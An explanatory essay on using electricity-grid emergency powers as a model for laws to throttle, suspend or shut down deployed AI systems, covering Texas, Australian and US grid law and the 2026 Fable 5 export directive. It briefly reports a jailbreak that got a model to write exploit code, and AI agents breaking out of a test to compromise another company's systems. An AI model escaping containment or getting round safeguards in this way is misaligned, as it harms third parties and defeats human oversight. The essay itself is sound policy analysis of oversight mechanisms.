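# Emergency powers over electricity grids as a model for slowing or stopping deployed AI systems

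## How a power grid is kept in balance, and what throttling an AI system means

Emergency powers over electricity grids give the body that balances a grid legal authority to order private power plants to raise or lower their output, and to have customers cut off, when the grid is in danger. Rules set out when these powers may be used, the order in which measures are taken, how payment works and how the actions are later reviewed. In 2026, American officials and lawmakers began to use, or propose, similar authority to slow, suspend or shut down AI systems already in use. Grid powers are a natural model to examine because grid operators have long experience of commanding private equipment quickly. Whether the model fits depends first on how power grids and AI systems work.

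### Why supply and demand must match

The wires of a grid store almost no electricity, so power plants and batteries must supply it at the same instant customers use it. Operators track this balance through frequency, the number of times per second that alternating current swings back and forth, which is 50 hertz (Hz) in Europe and Australia and 60 Hz in North America. *What is frequency?*, a guide from Britain's system operator, NESO, explains that frequency falls when demand exceeds supply and rises when supply exceeds demand. NESO has to keep it within 0.5 Hz of 50 Hz and aims to keep it within 0.2 Hz.

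The reason lies in the power plants. Coal, gas and hydroelectric plants make electricity with heavy spinning machines, and the speed of the spin sets the frequency. If customers draw more power than the plants are putting in, the difference comes out of the rotation, and the machines slow down. Inside Energy's *What Keeps Our Electric Grid Humming?* (2015) compares these machines to shock absorbers; engineers call the property inertia. Conservation of energy gives the speed of the fall:

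rate of change of frequency = f × (supply − demand) ÷ (2 × E)

Here f is the frequency and E is the energy stored in all the spinning machines. As an illustration, suppose a 1,500-megawatt plant fails on a 50 Hz grid whose machines store 150,000 megawatt-seconds. Frequency starts to fall by a quarter of a hertz per second, and if nothing responds, it leaves NESO's permitted band in two seconds. No human can act that fast, so the first response has to be automatic. NESO buys a service that reacts within half a second. Wind and solar farms add little spinning mass, so as they replace older plants, E shrinks and the same fault changes the frequency faster.

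Grid operators monitor more than frequency. The US Department of Energy groups their work into frequency response, balancing and voltage control, and operators use both automatic and manual controls to do it.

### How a shortage becomes a blackout

A shortage alone would leave some customers without power, but it can become a general blackout. Running too slowly for too long can damage a generator, so protective devices disconnect it when frequency stays low. That removes supply, which lowers the frequency further and causes more plants to disconnect.

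Texas came close to this on 15 February 2021. A winter storm had disabled power plants across the grid run by the Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), which covers most of the state. FERC's *The February 2021 Cold Weather Outages* (2021) puts the average loss at 34,000 megawatts over more than two days, nearly half of the highest winter demand ERCOT had recorded. ERCOT began ordering customers cut off at 1:20 a.m., according to S&P Global (2021), but plants kept failing. Community Impact's *Texas power system was less than 5 minutes from collapse* (2021) reports that ERCOT had already removed 2,000 megawatts of demand when frequency fell below 59.4 Hz. It then ordered another 3,000 megawatts cut. Frequency recovered for a few seconds before sinking to 59.302 Hz, and at 1:55 a.m. ERCOT ordered a further cut of 3,500 megawatts.

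If the grid's frequency had stayed below 59.4 Hz for nine minutes, more plants would have tripped. It stayed there for four minutes and 23 seconds, which left the widely reported margin of four minutes and 37 seconds. ERCOT's chief executive, Bill Magness, said a statewide blackout could have taken weeks or longer to repair. In written answers to Congress, ERCOT (2021) credited the cuts in customer demand with preventing a possible blackout.

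A grid can also collapse for reasons other than a shortage of power. On 28 April 2025, mainland Spain and Portugal lost all power. The expert panel of ENTSO-E (2026), the association of European transmission operators, traced the blackout to fast rises in voltage and a cascade of disconnecting generators. The cascade took about 90 seconds, and restoration took 12 hours in Portugal and 16 in Spain, according to the trade publication Digital Substation. Operators need to diagnose an emergency correctly as well as have the power to act, because cutting off customers, which worked in Texas, tends to raise voltage and could have made this kind of emergency worse.

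These timescales are the main argument for letting one body command equipment it does not own. Every plant on a connected grid shares one frequency, so one owner's failure endangers all the others and their customers. No single owner can see total supply and demand, and there is no time to negotiate with each one. The argument is much stronger for orders that last minutes or hours than for orders that last months.

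### Who gives the orders, and what they order

Four types of organization share the work of running a power grid. The system operator balances the grid minute by minute and gives instructions to those connected to it. The network owner, often a local utility, owns the lines and substations and does the physical switching. A regulator approves the rules and oversees their enforcement. The government makes the underlying law and, in some emergencies, gives orders itself.

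In the United States, two bodies share the third role. After blackouts hit the Northeast in 2003, Congress authorised the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) to oversee reliability rules, but an industry body, the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), writes them. Macey, Welton and Wiseman (2024), in *Grid Reliability in the Electric Era*, call NERC a self-regulatory organisation and think it has had far too little scrutiny for its importance. Separate operators run the grid, such as ERCOT and PJM Interconnection, the largest in the country. Under a plan PJM put forward in August 2026, it would notify utilities, which would then reduce or transfer the demand of data centres and other large users, according to the Reuters report quoted in Slashdot's *US Grid Operator PJM Proposes Forcing Data Center Off Grid During Emergencies*.

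The operator's instructions vary in strength. Routine instructions are called dispatch, and they tell a plant, battery or flexible customer to run at a given level. For example, NESO's control room asks generators to increase output when demand is rising.

Curtailment is an ordered reduction in either the supply of electricity or the demand for it. A Reuters report reposted by C3 describes a case in PJM's territory where a sudden surplus of electricity made PJM and the utility Dominion Energy scale back power plants to avoid cascading outages. Customers can also agree to reduce demand voluntarily, which is not curtailment in the strict sense. *OpenAI pledges data center power cuts* (Geman, 2026) reports that OpenAI has promised to use less electricity at the US data centre campuses it directly develops when emergencies strain the grid.

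Load shedding means deliberately cutting off customers to prevent a wider collapse. The grid operator specifies how much load to cut, such as the 3,500 megawatts in Texas, and utilities do it by switching off whole circuits. The total in the 2021 storm reached 23,418 megawatts of firm load, which is demand that operators cut only as a last resort. It was the largest load-shedding event in American history.

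Disconnection cuts one plant or customer off from the network. Under a law Texas passed in June 2025, utilities are to disconnect large consumers such as data centres when demand is excessive, according to GCN's *States consider emergency cutoffs as AI strains power grid* (2025). Unlike ordinary load shedding, this lets the utility leave nearby houses connected.

### How a deployed AI model runs

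An AI model is a large file of numbers, called weights, that are adjusted during training until the model performs well. To use the model, a company loads a copy of the weights onto specialised chips in a data centre. When someone sends a question or a task, the chips compute a response, which is called inference. A popular model runs as many identical copies at once, each processing requests from many people in batches.

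Most users reach a model through an app or a programmatic interface, which lets their own software send it requests, and never handle the weights themselves. The company serving the model checks the account, counts the requests and returns the answers. It also sets rate limits, which cap how much an account may ask for in a given time. Companies routinely use these limits to share out scarce chips and discourage abuse, so they already have a way to throttle models served this way.

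Who can throttle an AI system depends on who runs that copy of the model. The developer, the company that trained the model, may serve it from its own machines, a cloud company may offer it to clients, or a customer may run a copy on machines it owns or rents. A company that runs the model or builds a product on it is a deployer. Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026), in *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, point out that serving a model takes far less computing power than training it, so the places that could run one are smaller, more numerous and harder to spot than those that could train one. They imagine a mid-sized firm that licenses a leading model's weights, adapts them for cyber operations and runs the result in rented space in a data centre. The licence limits what the firm may build and sell, but it gives the developer no means of switching the adapted system off. Where a developer publishes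 its weights for anyone to download, nobody has a list of the copies.

### Throttling, suspension and shutdown

Throttling an AI system means limiting its rate of inference, user access or computing power without stopping it. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill introduced in July, lists these three limits. A lower rate of inference makes answers come more slowly, restricting access leaves some users with less or none, and allocating less computing power leaves the same users sharing fewer chips.

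Engineers have shown that they can slow AI computing on command, although their purpose was to save electricity. *OpenG2G* (2026), which describes a simulator for data centres and grids, lists settings that operators can change quickly without halting service, such as batch size, the number of requests a chip handles together. *Power-Flexible AI Data Centers* (2026) reports a live test in which grid partners sent a computing cluster a surprise emergency instruction modelled on a past loss of generation. The cluster cut its power use by about 30 per cent within 40 seconds. In longer trials, it held reductions of 10 to 40 per cent for two to ten hours. The controller slowed or postponed low-priority work first, so the most important jobs kept nearly their full speed.

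This is good evidence that throttling is technically feasible at a cooperative site, but weaker evidence that it would work as a safety measure. The controller ranked jobs by their importance to users, whereas an order against a dangerous use would require ranking them by hazard, which is much harder. Slowing a system also helps most when the harm grows with volume, as with thousands of automated break-in attempts, and does little when a single answer is enough to do the damage.

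The House bill lists a different measure for that second problem, which is to disable or restrict one capability. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, voluntarily did something similar when it released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. The legal scholar Perez (2026) recounts in *The Law of Stop* that filters passed any request that touched on cybersecurity, biology or chemistry to a weaker model.

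Suspension is a temporary halt to an AI service, and it can cover anything from a single request to the whole service for every user. The software company MuleSoft, part of Salesforce, sells a product for stopping AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with tools such as browsers and company databases. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) reports that an operator can use it to halt one request, a session, an agent or, in an emergency, a company's whole account.

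Shutting down a model means stopping it from running entirely, without deleting it. Under the House bill, a company that receives an emergency order must preserve the weights and operating records, so it could restart the same model later. The bill uses "throttling", "suspending" and "shutting down" without defining them, so a developer can stop every copy on its own machines and truthfully report that it has shut the model down while copies keep running on other companies' machines.

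### Why the question arose in 2026

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two new models, Fable 5 and the less restricted Mythos 5. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. General access to Fable 5 returned on 1 July. Later in July OpenAI disclosed that AI agents had broken out of an internal test and compromised the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The AI Kill Switch Act followed within days. In September the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind publicly backed slowing AI development.

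### The comparison, and who has drawn it

The feature of grid law worth testing against AI is a standing, graduated and reviewable power over private assets, used against a shared danger. The power is standing because it exists before the emergency, so everyone concerned can prepare for it. It is graduated because milder measures are available before severe ones, and reviewable because someone outside the control room can later examine and correct an order. The June directive had little of this. The government based it on export-control law and never published it. Perez quotes Anthropic's objection that any power to block a deployment should belong to a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Grid law at its best comes fairly close to that description. The "shared danger" part may not apply to AI. A grid has one frequency, which every operator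 can read off a meter. Nothing comparable measures how close an AI system is to causing a disaster, and one developer's failure does not automatically bring down the others.

Nobody appears to have developed this comparison in detail. The nearest attempt is Christopher Covino's essay for CEPA, *A High Voltage Vision to Regulate AI*, which proposes NERC as a model for an AI standards body with government oversight. The essay draws on how the grid's rules are made but leaves out the power to command equipment in an emergency. Even as a model for standards, the grid has lost influence relative to finance. A 2026 essay in Lawfare traces how a proposal for an AI version of the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, the body through which American brokers police themselves under federal supervision, won Google's support and then reached the White House.

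Writers on emergency stops for AI mention the power grid mostly in passing. In *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, Gruetzemacher (2026) proposes automatic "circuit-breakers" for accidents and escalating measures against a system that resists control. He compares the circuit-breakers to safety mechanisms in financial markets, nuclear plants and grids, but does not develop the grid comparison when setting out the scheme. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) lists the power grid among the complex systems in which AI might set off cascading failures.

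Perez gives the most detailed account of how law organises a stop, using escalators, process plants and railways as his industrial cases. The railway is most like a grid because halting one train affects the others, so somebody has to coordinate the stop across the network. His broader point that stopping is an institutional practice, of which a switch is only one part, applies readily to electricity. Klaassen and Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, find the basic terms of the proposed AI powers still unclear, including who would use them and what would justify their use. Alan Rozenshtein, as summarised in Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026), argues that the federal government has enormous power over leading AI models but no coherent framework for using it. Grid law has detailed answers to these questions, but matching those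 answers to AI is mostly inference from two separate bodies of law.

Colgan and colleagues ask whether American authorities could stop a runaway AI system by cutting off its electricity. Using grid law as a pattern for AI law is a separate idea, and it could work even if cutting the power would not.

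## Who may give orders to privately owned power assets

Companies own many of the power plants, lines and data centres on a modern grid, but system operators and ministers can give them orders. A system operator has a standing power, which owners accept when they take a licence, register in a market or sign a connection agreement. A minister has an emergency power, which comes directly from statute and does not require the owner's prior agreement. Either may order a power station to start up within the hour, so the two powers can look the same to its staff. The main difference is how much the owner could have known about the terms when building the plant.

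### The duty to obey a reliability coordinator

Every part of the North American grid has a reliability coordinator, which watches a whole regional network and can instruct the companies running pieces of it. PJM and ERCOT hold this role for their own systems. The duty to obey comes from a NERC standard that parts of Canada also use. *Standard IRO-001-4 Reliability Coordination* (2017), as published by Quebec's energy regulator, the Régie de l'énergie, requires four kinds of organisation to comply with the coordinator's operating instructions: transmission operators, which run the high-voltage lines; balancing authorities, which match supply with demand in an area; generator operators; and distribution providers, which deliver power to customers.

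A company may refuse the coordinator's order only if it is physically unable to carry it out, or if doing so would violate a safety, equipment, regulatory or statutory requirement. A plant owner who would lose money by running, or who thinks the coordinator has misread the situation, has to comply and argue afterwards.

An owner could use the equipment ground to avoid its duty to obey orders, because it knows its own turbines far better than any coordinator does. Record-keeping helps prevent this. NERC's *Standard IRO-001-4 Reliability Coordination*, as British Columbia applies it, lists dated logs, voice recordings and transcripts as proof of compliance, and a company that refuses an order needs evidence to justify it.

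The list of organisations does not include customers. A data centre that only buys electricity is neither a generator operator nor a distribution provider, so on this wording the coordinator cannot instruct it directly. Instead, the coordinator instructs the utility, which disconnects the data centre. Any authority the utility has over its customer must come from another source, such as the terms of service or a state law.

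If a power plant has used up the emissions its permit allows, its operator may lawfully refuse to run it, even while the grid is failing. Ministers can use emergency powers to close this gap.

### How an Australian direction gets its force

The Australian Energy Market Operator (AEMO) runs the power system and wholesale market in the country's eastern and southern states. Its authority comes from the National Electricity Law, which each participating state applies as its own law, and from the more detailed National Electricity Rules. Companies that take part in the market must register or obtain an exemption, and registered companies are subject to AEMO's orders.

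In the version in force in New South Wales until November 2025, section 116 of the *National Electricity (NSW) Law No 20a of 1997* (NSW Parliamentary Counsel's Office, 2025) allows the Australian Energy Market Operator (AEMO) to direct a registered participant when it considers this necessary to maintain power system security or for public safety. The permitted actions explicitly include switching off a generator, taking equipment into or out of service, raising or lowering output, shutting down an operation, shedding or restoring load, and anything else necessary for the same purposes.

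AEMO may also authorise someone else to act in a participant's place, but that person must first direct the participant to take the action and allow a reasonable period to do so. Failing to comply "without reasonable excuse", or obstructing someone who is using the power, carries a maximum penalty of A$34,000 for an individual and A$170,000 for a company, before adjustment for inflation.

In return, the Law protects AEMO and any participant following its direction from liability for civil damages over the action, unless they acted in bad faith. This protection probably speeds up compliance more than the fines do. A plant that shuts down on AEMO's order may be breaking a supply contract, and without the protection its lawyers would have good reason to ask for time.

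Chapter 4 of the *National Electricity Rules Version 125* (2019), made by the Australian Energy Market Commission (AEMC), sets the conditions under which AEMO may use this broad power to intervene in the spot market and issue directions. Clause 4.8.9 divides these orders by recipient, according to AEMO's *Procedures for Issue of Directions and Clause 4.8.9 Instructions* (2024). A "direction" in the narrow sense concerns scheduled plant, meaning equipment that takes part in AEMO's central dispatch, or other generating units in the market. A "clause 4.8.9 instruction" concerns anything else, including networks and customers outside the dispatch system. Orders to shed load are usually instructions to the company that runs the transmission network. Both kinds of order are binding, but the special rules on market prices and compensation apply only to directions.

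The Australian Energy Market Operator (AEMO) must give the market a chance to resolve a problem before issuing a direction. It announces the problem, works out the latest time at which it could intervene, and telephones the owners of suitable plant to ask about availability, start-up time and cost. It issues a direction only if, by that deadline, it expects neither the market nor its reserve contracts to meet the whole need. The control room must then say explicitly that the call is a direction, so that the person answering knows it is an order rather than a request. A company that cannot comply must tell AEMO immediately, and AEMO must revoke the direction once the need has passed.

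### What section 202(c) permits, word by word

The American provision on ministerial power is much shorter and looser. govinfo's *Title 16—Conservation § 824a* reproduces the statute, which still names "the Commission" as the holder because Congress wrote it for the Federal Power Commission in 1935. The Energy Secretary has held the power since the Department of Energy was created in 1977.

PJM's *FPA 202(c) Temporary Connection and Exchange of Facilities during Emergency* (2024) sets out the operative sentence. The Secretary may use the power in wartime, or after determining that an emergency exists because of a sudden increase in demand, a shortage of electricity, equipment, fuel or water, "or other causes". The Secretary may act on a complaint or unprompted, "with or without notice, hearing, or report", and may order whatever measure "in its judgment" will best meet the emergency and serve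 the public interest. The sentence does not require the Secretary to consult the grid operator or try milder measures first.

The sentence is more specific about what the Secretary may order:

- **"Temporary connections of facilities"** covers joining equipment or networks that do not normally operate together.
- **"Generation"** covers running a power plant. The Energy Secretary has relied on it to keep the J.H. Campbell coal plant in Michigan open past its planned closing date.
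- **"Delivery"** covers supplying electricity to a recipient.
- **"Interchange"** covers exchanges between neighbouring systems.
- **"Transmission"** covers carrying electricity over the high-voltage lines.

The same subsection protects a company from liability under environmental law for actions it must take to comply with an order. This protection covers a plant that could refuse a reliability coordinator's instruction because it has reached its emissions limit. An order that may conflict with environmental rules expires after at most 90 days, but the Secretary can renew it.

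On a plain reading, section 202(c) lets the Secretary keep electricity flowing but not cut off a customer. Every item on the list is about producing electricity or getting it to someone. The Secretary may order a connection, but the text does not mention disconnection, curtailment or load shedding.

The statute can also reasonably be read to allow some customers to be cut off. The Secretary may require "such" delivery as will best meet the emergency, and during a shortage, requiring delivery to a hospital means that other customers go without. That could support an order telling a utility whom to serve first, even if some customers lose supply. It gives little support to an order meant only to switch off one customer while electricity is plentiful, which is probably what an order aimed at a dangerous AI system would look like. The word "generation" offers an indirect way to reduce a site's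 use of the grid, since a site that runs its own generators takes less from it. The department's January 2026 orders on backup generation worked along these lines. All of this is inference from the wording, and a court might read the statute more broadly.

Section 202(c) is an awkward template for an AI law, even though it is the best-known grid emergency power in the United States. Someone drafting an emergency stop might want its speed and breadth, but nearly all the actions it names involve running equipment rather than stopping it. Section 116 of the Australian Law is closer to what such a drafter would need.

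### Texas Senate Bill 6

Senate Bill 6, the Texas law of June 2025 that lets utilities disconnect data centres, covers customers that the NERC standard leaves out. The enrolled text, Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 6*, contains two compulsory arrangements and a paid one, which apply to different customers at different times. Utility Dive's report on the signing described the law more simply, as mandatory curtailment paired with a voluntary programme.

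**Curtailment during firm load shedding.** Each utility that serves a customer at transmission voltage, which in practice means a very large user, must have a protocol for curtailing that customer during firm load shedding. The utility must make sure "any necessary equipment or technology" is in place before the customer connects. During an event, it should confer with the customer, as far as feasible, to coordinate the curtailment. The duty covers only loads connected after 31 December 2025, and it exempts critical industrial customers and critical natural gas facilities. The 75-megawatt threshold usually cited in news reports about the law does not apply to this part.

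**Backup generation.** The Texas standards for new or expanded connections apply where the total load at one site would exceed 75 megawatts, though the Public Utility Commission of Texas, the state regulator, may set a lower figure if it finds that necessary. These customers must disclose any on-site backup generators that can serve at least half the site's demand and cannot export to the grid. Once ERCOT, the grid operator, has used all its available market services except those that respond to frequency, it may direct the utility to make the customer run those generators or reduce its load. This can happen before firm load shedding starts, so a data centre may have to leave the grid while every household still has power. The instruction does not authorise the customer to breach emissions limits, which is a constraint because backup generators often burn diesel under permits that restrict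 their hours.

ERCOT must also develop a service to buy reductions in electricity use competitively from customers of at least 75 megawatts ahead of an expected emergency. These customers get at least 24 hours' notice and must stay curtailed until the alert ends or ERCOT can safely bring them back. Customers that already cut their use when prices rise cannot take part, presumably because ERCOT would be paying for reductions it would get anyway.

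The law also covers a data centre that shares a site with an existing power plant. ERCOT has 120 days to study a proposal to share a site once it has the necessary information, and the commission then has 60 days to approve it, refuse it or attach conditions. If the commission does nothing, the proposal counts as approved.

An early test came in July 2026, when the commission ruled on a 260-megawatt AI data centre beside a wind farm of about the same capacity. It was the second data centre planned for the site and would bring the combined load to about 525 megawatts. According to Utility Dive, the developer, Crusoe, and the intended operator, Ensign, argued that forcing the entire site offline was disproportionate because the first data centre was already subject to curtailment. The commission disagreed, saying that leaving the second data centre running while the first shut down would defeat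 the aim of making the wind farm's output available to everyone else.

The order requires the data centre to be able to shed its full load within 30 minutes, by opening a physical breaker if necessary. ERCOT should give 60 minutes' notice "when practicable". The site may not take part in paid demand response tied to the arrangement, so the commission treated the ability to shut down quickly as an unpaid condition of the connection. Chris Talley, co-founder of GridTracker, thought the ruling in effect required full backup capacity, enough to run the site off-grid for a meaningful period, though he called that an "untested assumption".

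### The Texas rules in late 2026

Senate Bill 6 left much of the detail to the state utility commission, which issued the rules in parts. In an October 2025 presentation, the Public Utility Commission of Texas (2025) treated the compulsory curtailment protocol and the paid service as separate projects. For the paid service, staff were still asking which decisions the commission should make and which ERCOT could settle with its stakeholders.

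In June 2026 the commission approved a process for ERCOT to review large connection requests in groups, beginning with "Batch Zero". Utility Dive reported that ERCOT was then tracking more than 438 gigawatts of requests, nearly 90 per cent of them from data centres. The commission adopted the main connection standards on 18 September. *Texas PUC adopts softened rules on data center interconnection* (DiGangi, 2026) reports that it dropped a non-refundable fee from its March proposal and gave projects more time to start drawing power.

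By then Governor Greg Abbott had intervened. He told the commission and ERCOT to regulate data centres' use of the grid further, and in July the two bodies asked for more authority to do so (Weber, 2026, *Texas energy agencies want more authority over data centers*). In August he ordered an audit of every data centre request in the queue and paused new data centre connections while it ran. Projects that failed to disclose their ownership, finances, water use and effect on local communities could lose access to the grid (Patel, 2026, *Abbott Orders Full Audit of Texas Data Center Interconnection Queue*). So Texas had adopted its main standards for large connections by late 2026, while politicians were still arguing over who should get a connection.

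### Settling consent and equipment at connection

The most useful idea in Senate Bill 6 for anyone designing a similar power elsewhere is that Texas secures the right to curtail, and the hardware to do it, when the customer is requesting power from the grid. A company that needs several hundred megawatts has good reason to accept a remote-controlled breaker at that point, but it would have good reason to contest one three years later, when its chips are running and it has its own customers to serve.

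Setting the terms early also lets the company plan. A data centre developer that knows ERCOT may take the site off the grid at short notice can buy batteries, move urgent work elsewhere or build in another state. ERCOT also learns which backup generators it may need to command, because the law makes large customers disclose them before any emergency.

Connection terms can also govern how equipment responds automatically. Many data centres are programmed to disconnect from the grid when voltage dips, to protect expensive machines. If thousands of megawatts of demand disconnect at once, the grid suddenly has far too much supply. Texas rules therefore require large computing loads to stay connected through voltage dips, although a facility that fails to do so is not immediately penalised, according to an engineering firm cited by Utility Dive. The safest setting for the owner can be dangerous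 for everyone else, and it is much easier to agree on a different setting before the equipment is running.

Companies consent to these terms only in a limited sense. A company that needs a large grid supply in Texas cannot choose a grid without them, and Crusoe and Ensign objected to theirs and lost. The company gets only advance notice and the chance to decide not to go ahead, but that is still much more than the owner of a coal plant gets when a section 202(c) order arrives shortly before the plant is due to close.

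The approach's obvious weakness is that it doesn't cover existing loads. In Texas, the compulsory curtailment protocol does not apply to a large load that connected to the grid by the end of 2025, whatever its size.

Applying this to AI is an inference, since Senate Bill 6 regulates electricity use regardless of what the chips compute. Some AI transactions do resemble a grid connection, such as when a cloud company rents out chips, a developer opens its model to a business customer, or a firm takes a licensed copy of the weights. In each case, the party seeking access could agree in return to terms for stopping the system, including a tested means of carrying them out. The cyber firm that Colgan and colleagues imagined had a licence without any such terms.

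For a model whose weights anyone can download, the last chance to attach conditions is the decision to publish them. The Texas cut-off date suggests a similar problem for AI systems in general, because a law that works through new agreements would not affect existing deployments unless it also forced companies to reopen old agreements.

### Independent of whom?

Senate Bill 6 calls ERCOT the "independent organization", meaning mainly that it is independent of the companies that buy and sell power. An operator that owned power plants could order its competitors to shut down and call it an emergency, so owners have good reason to obey only a body with no stake in who has to shut down.

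Operators have less independence from government. The commission oversees ERCOT, and the governor's instructions in 2026 covered both. Those instructions concerned admission to the grid, which is a slower and more political decision than whose power to cut during an emergency. But controlling admission includes controlling the terms of connection, which give the operator much of its later authority.

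Unlike a grid operator, a minister belongs to a government that voters can remove. A minister can also weigh matters that operators should not have to decide, such as whether a hospital counts for more than a factory. But ministers also have energy policies, and an Energy Secretary who favours coal and can declare an emergency on his own judgment will attract suspicion even when the shortage is real.

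Australian law lets a minister set priorities in advance and leaves the technical decision during an emergency to the grid operator, AEMO. When AEMO acts as a state's system security coordinator, the minister may direct it on the order in which customers lose and regain supply, and on which loads are "sensitive" and need ministerial approval before AEMO cuts them. AEMO decides whether load shedding is necessary. If someone else is the coordinator, AEMO must use reasonable endeavours to get that person's approval before it sheds sensitive loads, and the coordinator may not unreasonably withhold it.

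The Law has a separate and much slower procedure for keeping an old power station open. In states that have adopted this part of the Law by regulation, a minister may order an owner who proposes to close a coal or gas unit early to keep it running. The minister must first negotiate in good faith, take AEMO's advice on the effects of closure and on the alternatives, and be satisfied that no alternative is reasonably practicable. The owner then receives a draft order and normally has 20 business days to comment, and the minister must publish reasons with the final order. For closures proposed after the scheme begins, the order cannot run beyond the closing date the owner had previously given AEMO. For closures proposed before then, it can last up to three years past the proposed date.

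Section 202(c) does not distinguish between sudden and foreseeable emergencies. It allows orders without notice or a hearing both for a storm tonight and for a plant retirement that the owner announced years ago. A comment period of twenty business days would be too long during the storm but manageable before the retirement. An AI law modeled on grid emergency powers would also have to choose whether to treat such cases differently, because an order to halt a system for an hour leaves much less time to hear from the company than an order to keep it off the market for months.

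## Who may order an AI system slowed or stopped

In June 2026, the US government wanted two AI models withheld from foreigners. It had no statute written for stopping an AI system, so it used export law. The European Union has a statute that covers withdrawing a model, and Congress, California and the United Kingdom are considering proposals. These laws and proposals give the power to very different bodies, none of which resembles a grid operator.

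### The export directive on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two versions of the same underlying model, on 9 June 2026. Fable 5 was public, while Mythos 5 had fewer filters and went only to a small group of partners for defensive security work. Three days later, the company received a letter from the Commerce Department. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the letter required it to suspend access for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. The letter cited national security but did not explain the specific concern.

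The order took effect at once, and Anthropic could not check nationality in real time, so Anthropic switched both models off for everybody within hours. Its other models kept running. An order can target particular users only if the operator is able to cut them off separately. Utilities have the same limitation and must switch off a whole circuit when a customer on it has no breaker of its own.

The concern was a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model that gets around its safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that researchers at Amazon had got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) contrasts the company's account with that of David Sacks, the former White House AI czar. Sacks said that officials asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw the model,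 that Anthropic refused, and that the government reluctantly imposed export controls as a last resort. *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (Lawrence, 2026) reports that a senior official blamed the company's "recklessness".

Anthropic replied that the technique was narrow and the vulnerabilities minor, and that other public models could find them without a jailbreak. It later tested eight other models, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, and all of them produced the same exploit demonstration. If the test was fair, withdrawing Fable 5 did very little to reduce the danger. But Anthropic ran the test on its own behalf, and the results don't show whether the company had refused a reasonable request. Anthropic also argued that no developer can make a model fully resistant to jailbreaks, so applying the same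 standard to every developer would stop nearly all new releases.

Access came back in stages. On 26 June the government approved Mythos 5 for a set of American organisations. In a letter quoted by Fortune (2026), Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that work with the company had "yielded significant progress". On 30 June Commerce lifted the controls on both Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* quotes the department's notice that exporting them no longer required a licence. Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July.

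By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocks the Amazon technique in more than 99 per cent of cases, though it also flags more harmless coding requests. One condition for lifting the controls, according to the German broadcaster DW, was that Anthropic would proactively detect and address security risks. Anthropic had also promised to give government testers earlier access to models that significantly advance capabilities relevant to national security.

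The episode shows that a government can stop a hosted model very quickly when the developer cooperates, but it offers much less guidance on when a government should. Maldonado points out in *Congress Can Bring Clarity to AI Shutdown Authority* that the two sides settled the matter through private letters and published no standard for what had triggered the order or what had satisfied the government's concern. Other developers therefore cannot tell from the episode what would lead to their own models being stopped.

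### How far export law reaches

The Commerce Department used an "is informed" letter, which lets its Bureau of Industry and Security tell one company, confidentially and in writing, that it now needs a licence for a particular kind of export. The requirement applies immediately, with no public consultation. The bureau had used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China, and Rozenshtein describes the June directive as the first use of export controls to restrict access to an AI model. The letter would stay in force until the bureau revised or rescinded it, according to HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5*.

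Whether the law supports such an order depends on whether using a model over the internet counts as exporting it. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* examines this question in detail, based on the letter as Bloomberg published it on 16 June. Export rules treat releasing "technology" or source code to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's home country. But someone who uses Fable 5 sends a prompt and gets an answer without seeing the weights or the code. In a 2016 rule, the bureau said that potential access to a technology was not a release of it. It has also classed cloud computing as a service that the rules do not cover.

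The government could answer that a determined user can extract much of a model's ability through distillation, by asking it an enormous number of questions and training another model on the replies. This argument is unconvincing, according to Harvard Law Review, because programmers can also laboriously reconstruct source code from the machine-readable version of a program, yet the rules expressly leave that version out of this category of export.

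Rozenshtein is more sympathetic and calls the authority plausible. A model's answer might be controlled technology if it contained information needed to build, say, a cyberweapon. This theory would more easily justify blocking certain answers than barring all foreigners from the model. He also notes that in January 2026 the House passed a bill to extend export controls to the remote use of American technology, which would hardly have been necessary if existing law already covered such use.

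The order may also have gone beyond one of the two provisions cited in the letter. That provision concerns military-intelligence uses by users from a defined set of countries, including Russia, China and Venezuela, but the order covered foreigners from every country. A company called Legion Legaltech challenged the directive in federal court on 23 June, a week before Commerce lifted it.

Even if the courts accepted every part of the government's theory, export law would be a poor way to stop an AI system in an emergency. It controls who receives something, so it does not obviously cover a dangerous system that an American company runs in the United States for American customers. Fable 5 became unavailable to Americans only because Anthropic could not distinguish them from other users. A developer that verified its users' nationality could have complied with the same letter and kept the model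 running for most of its domestic market.

The administration has since built a more permanent system, though it is no more open. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) examines this system, which amounts to federal licensing of AI models. The administration had not published the framework for it by mid-October, and it was still unclear which models the framework covered and who was allowed to read it.

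### The European Commission's power to withdraw a model

Article 93 of the EU AI Act, a regulation adopted in 2024, explicitly allows the European Commission to ask the supplier of a general-purpose AI model to restrict the model's availability, withdraw it from the market or recall it. General-purpose models can do a wide range of tasks, and other companies build them into their own products. As the Act defines the terms for AI systems, withdrawal prevents further supply, while recall can include disabling what customers already have.

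The Act calls these measures requests, but they are orders in practice, because a company that ignores one faces a fine of up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

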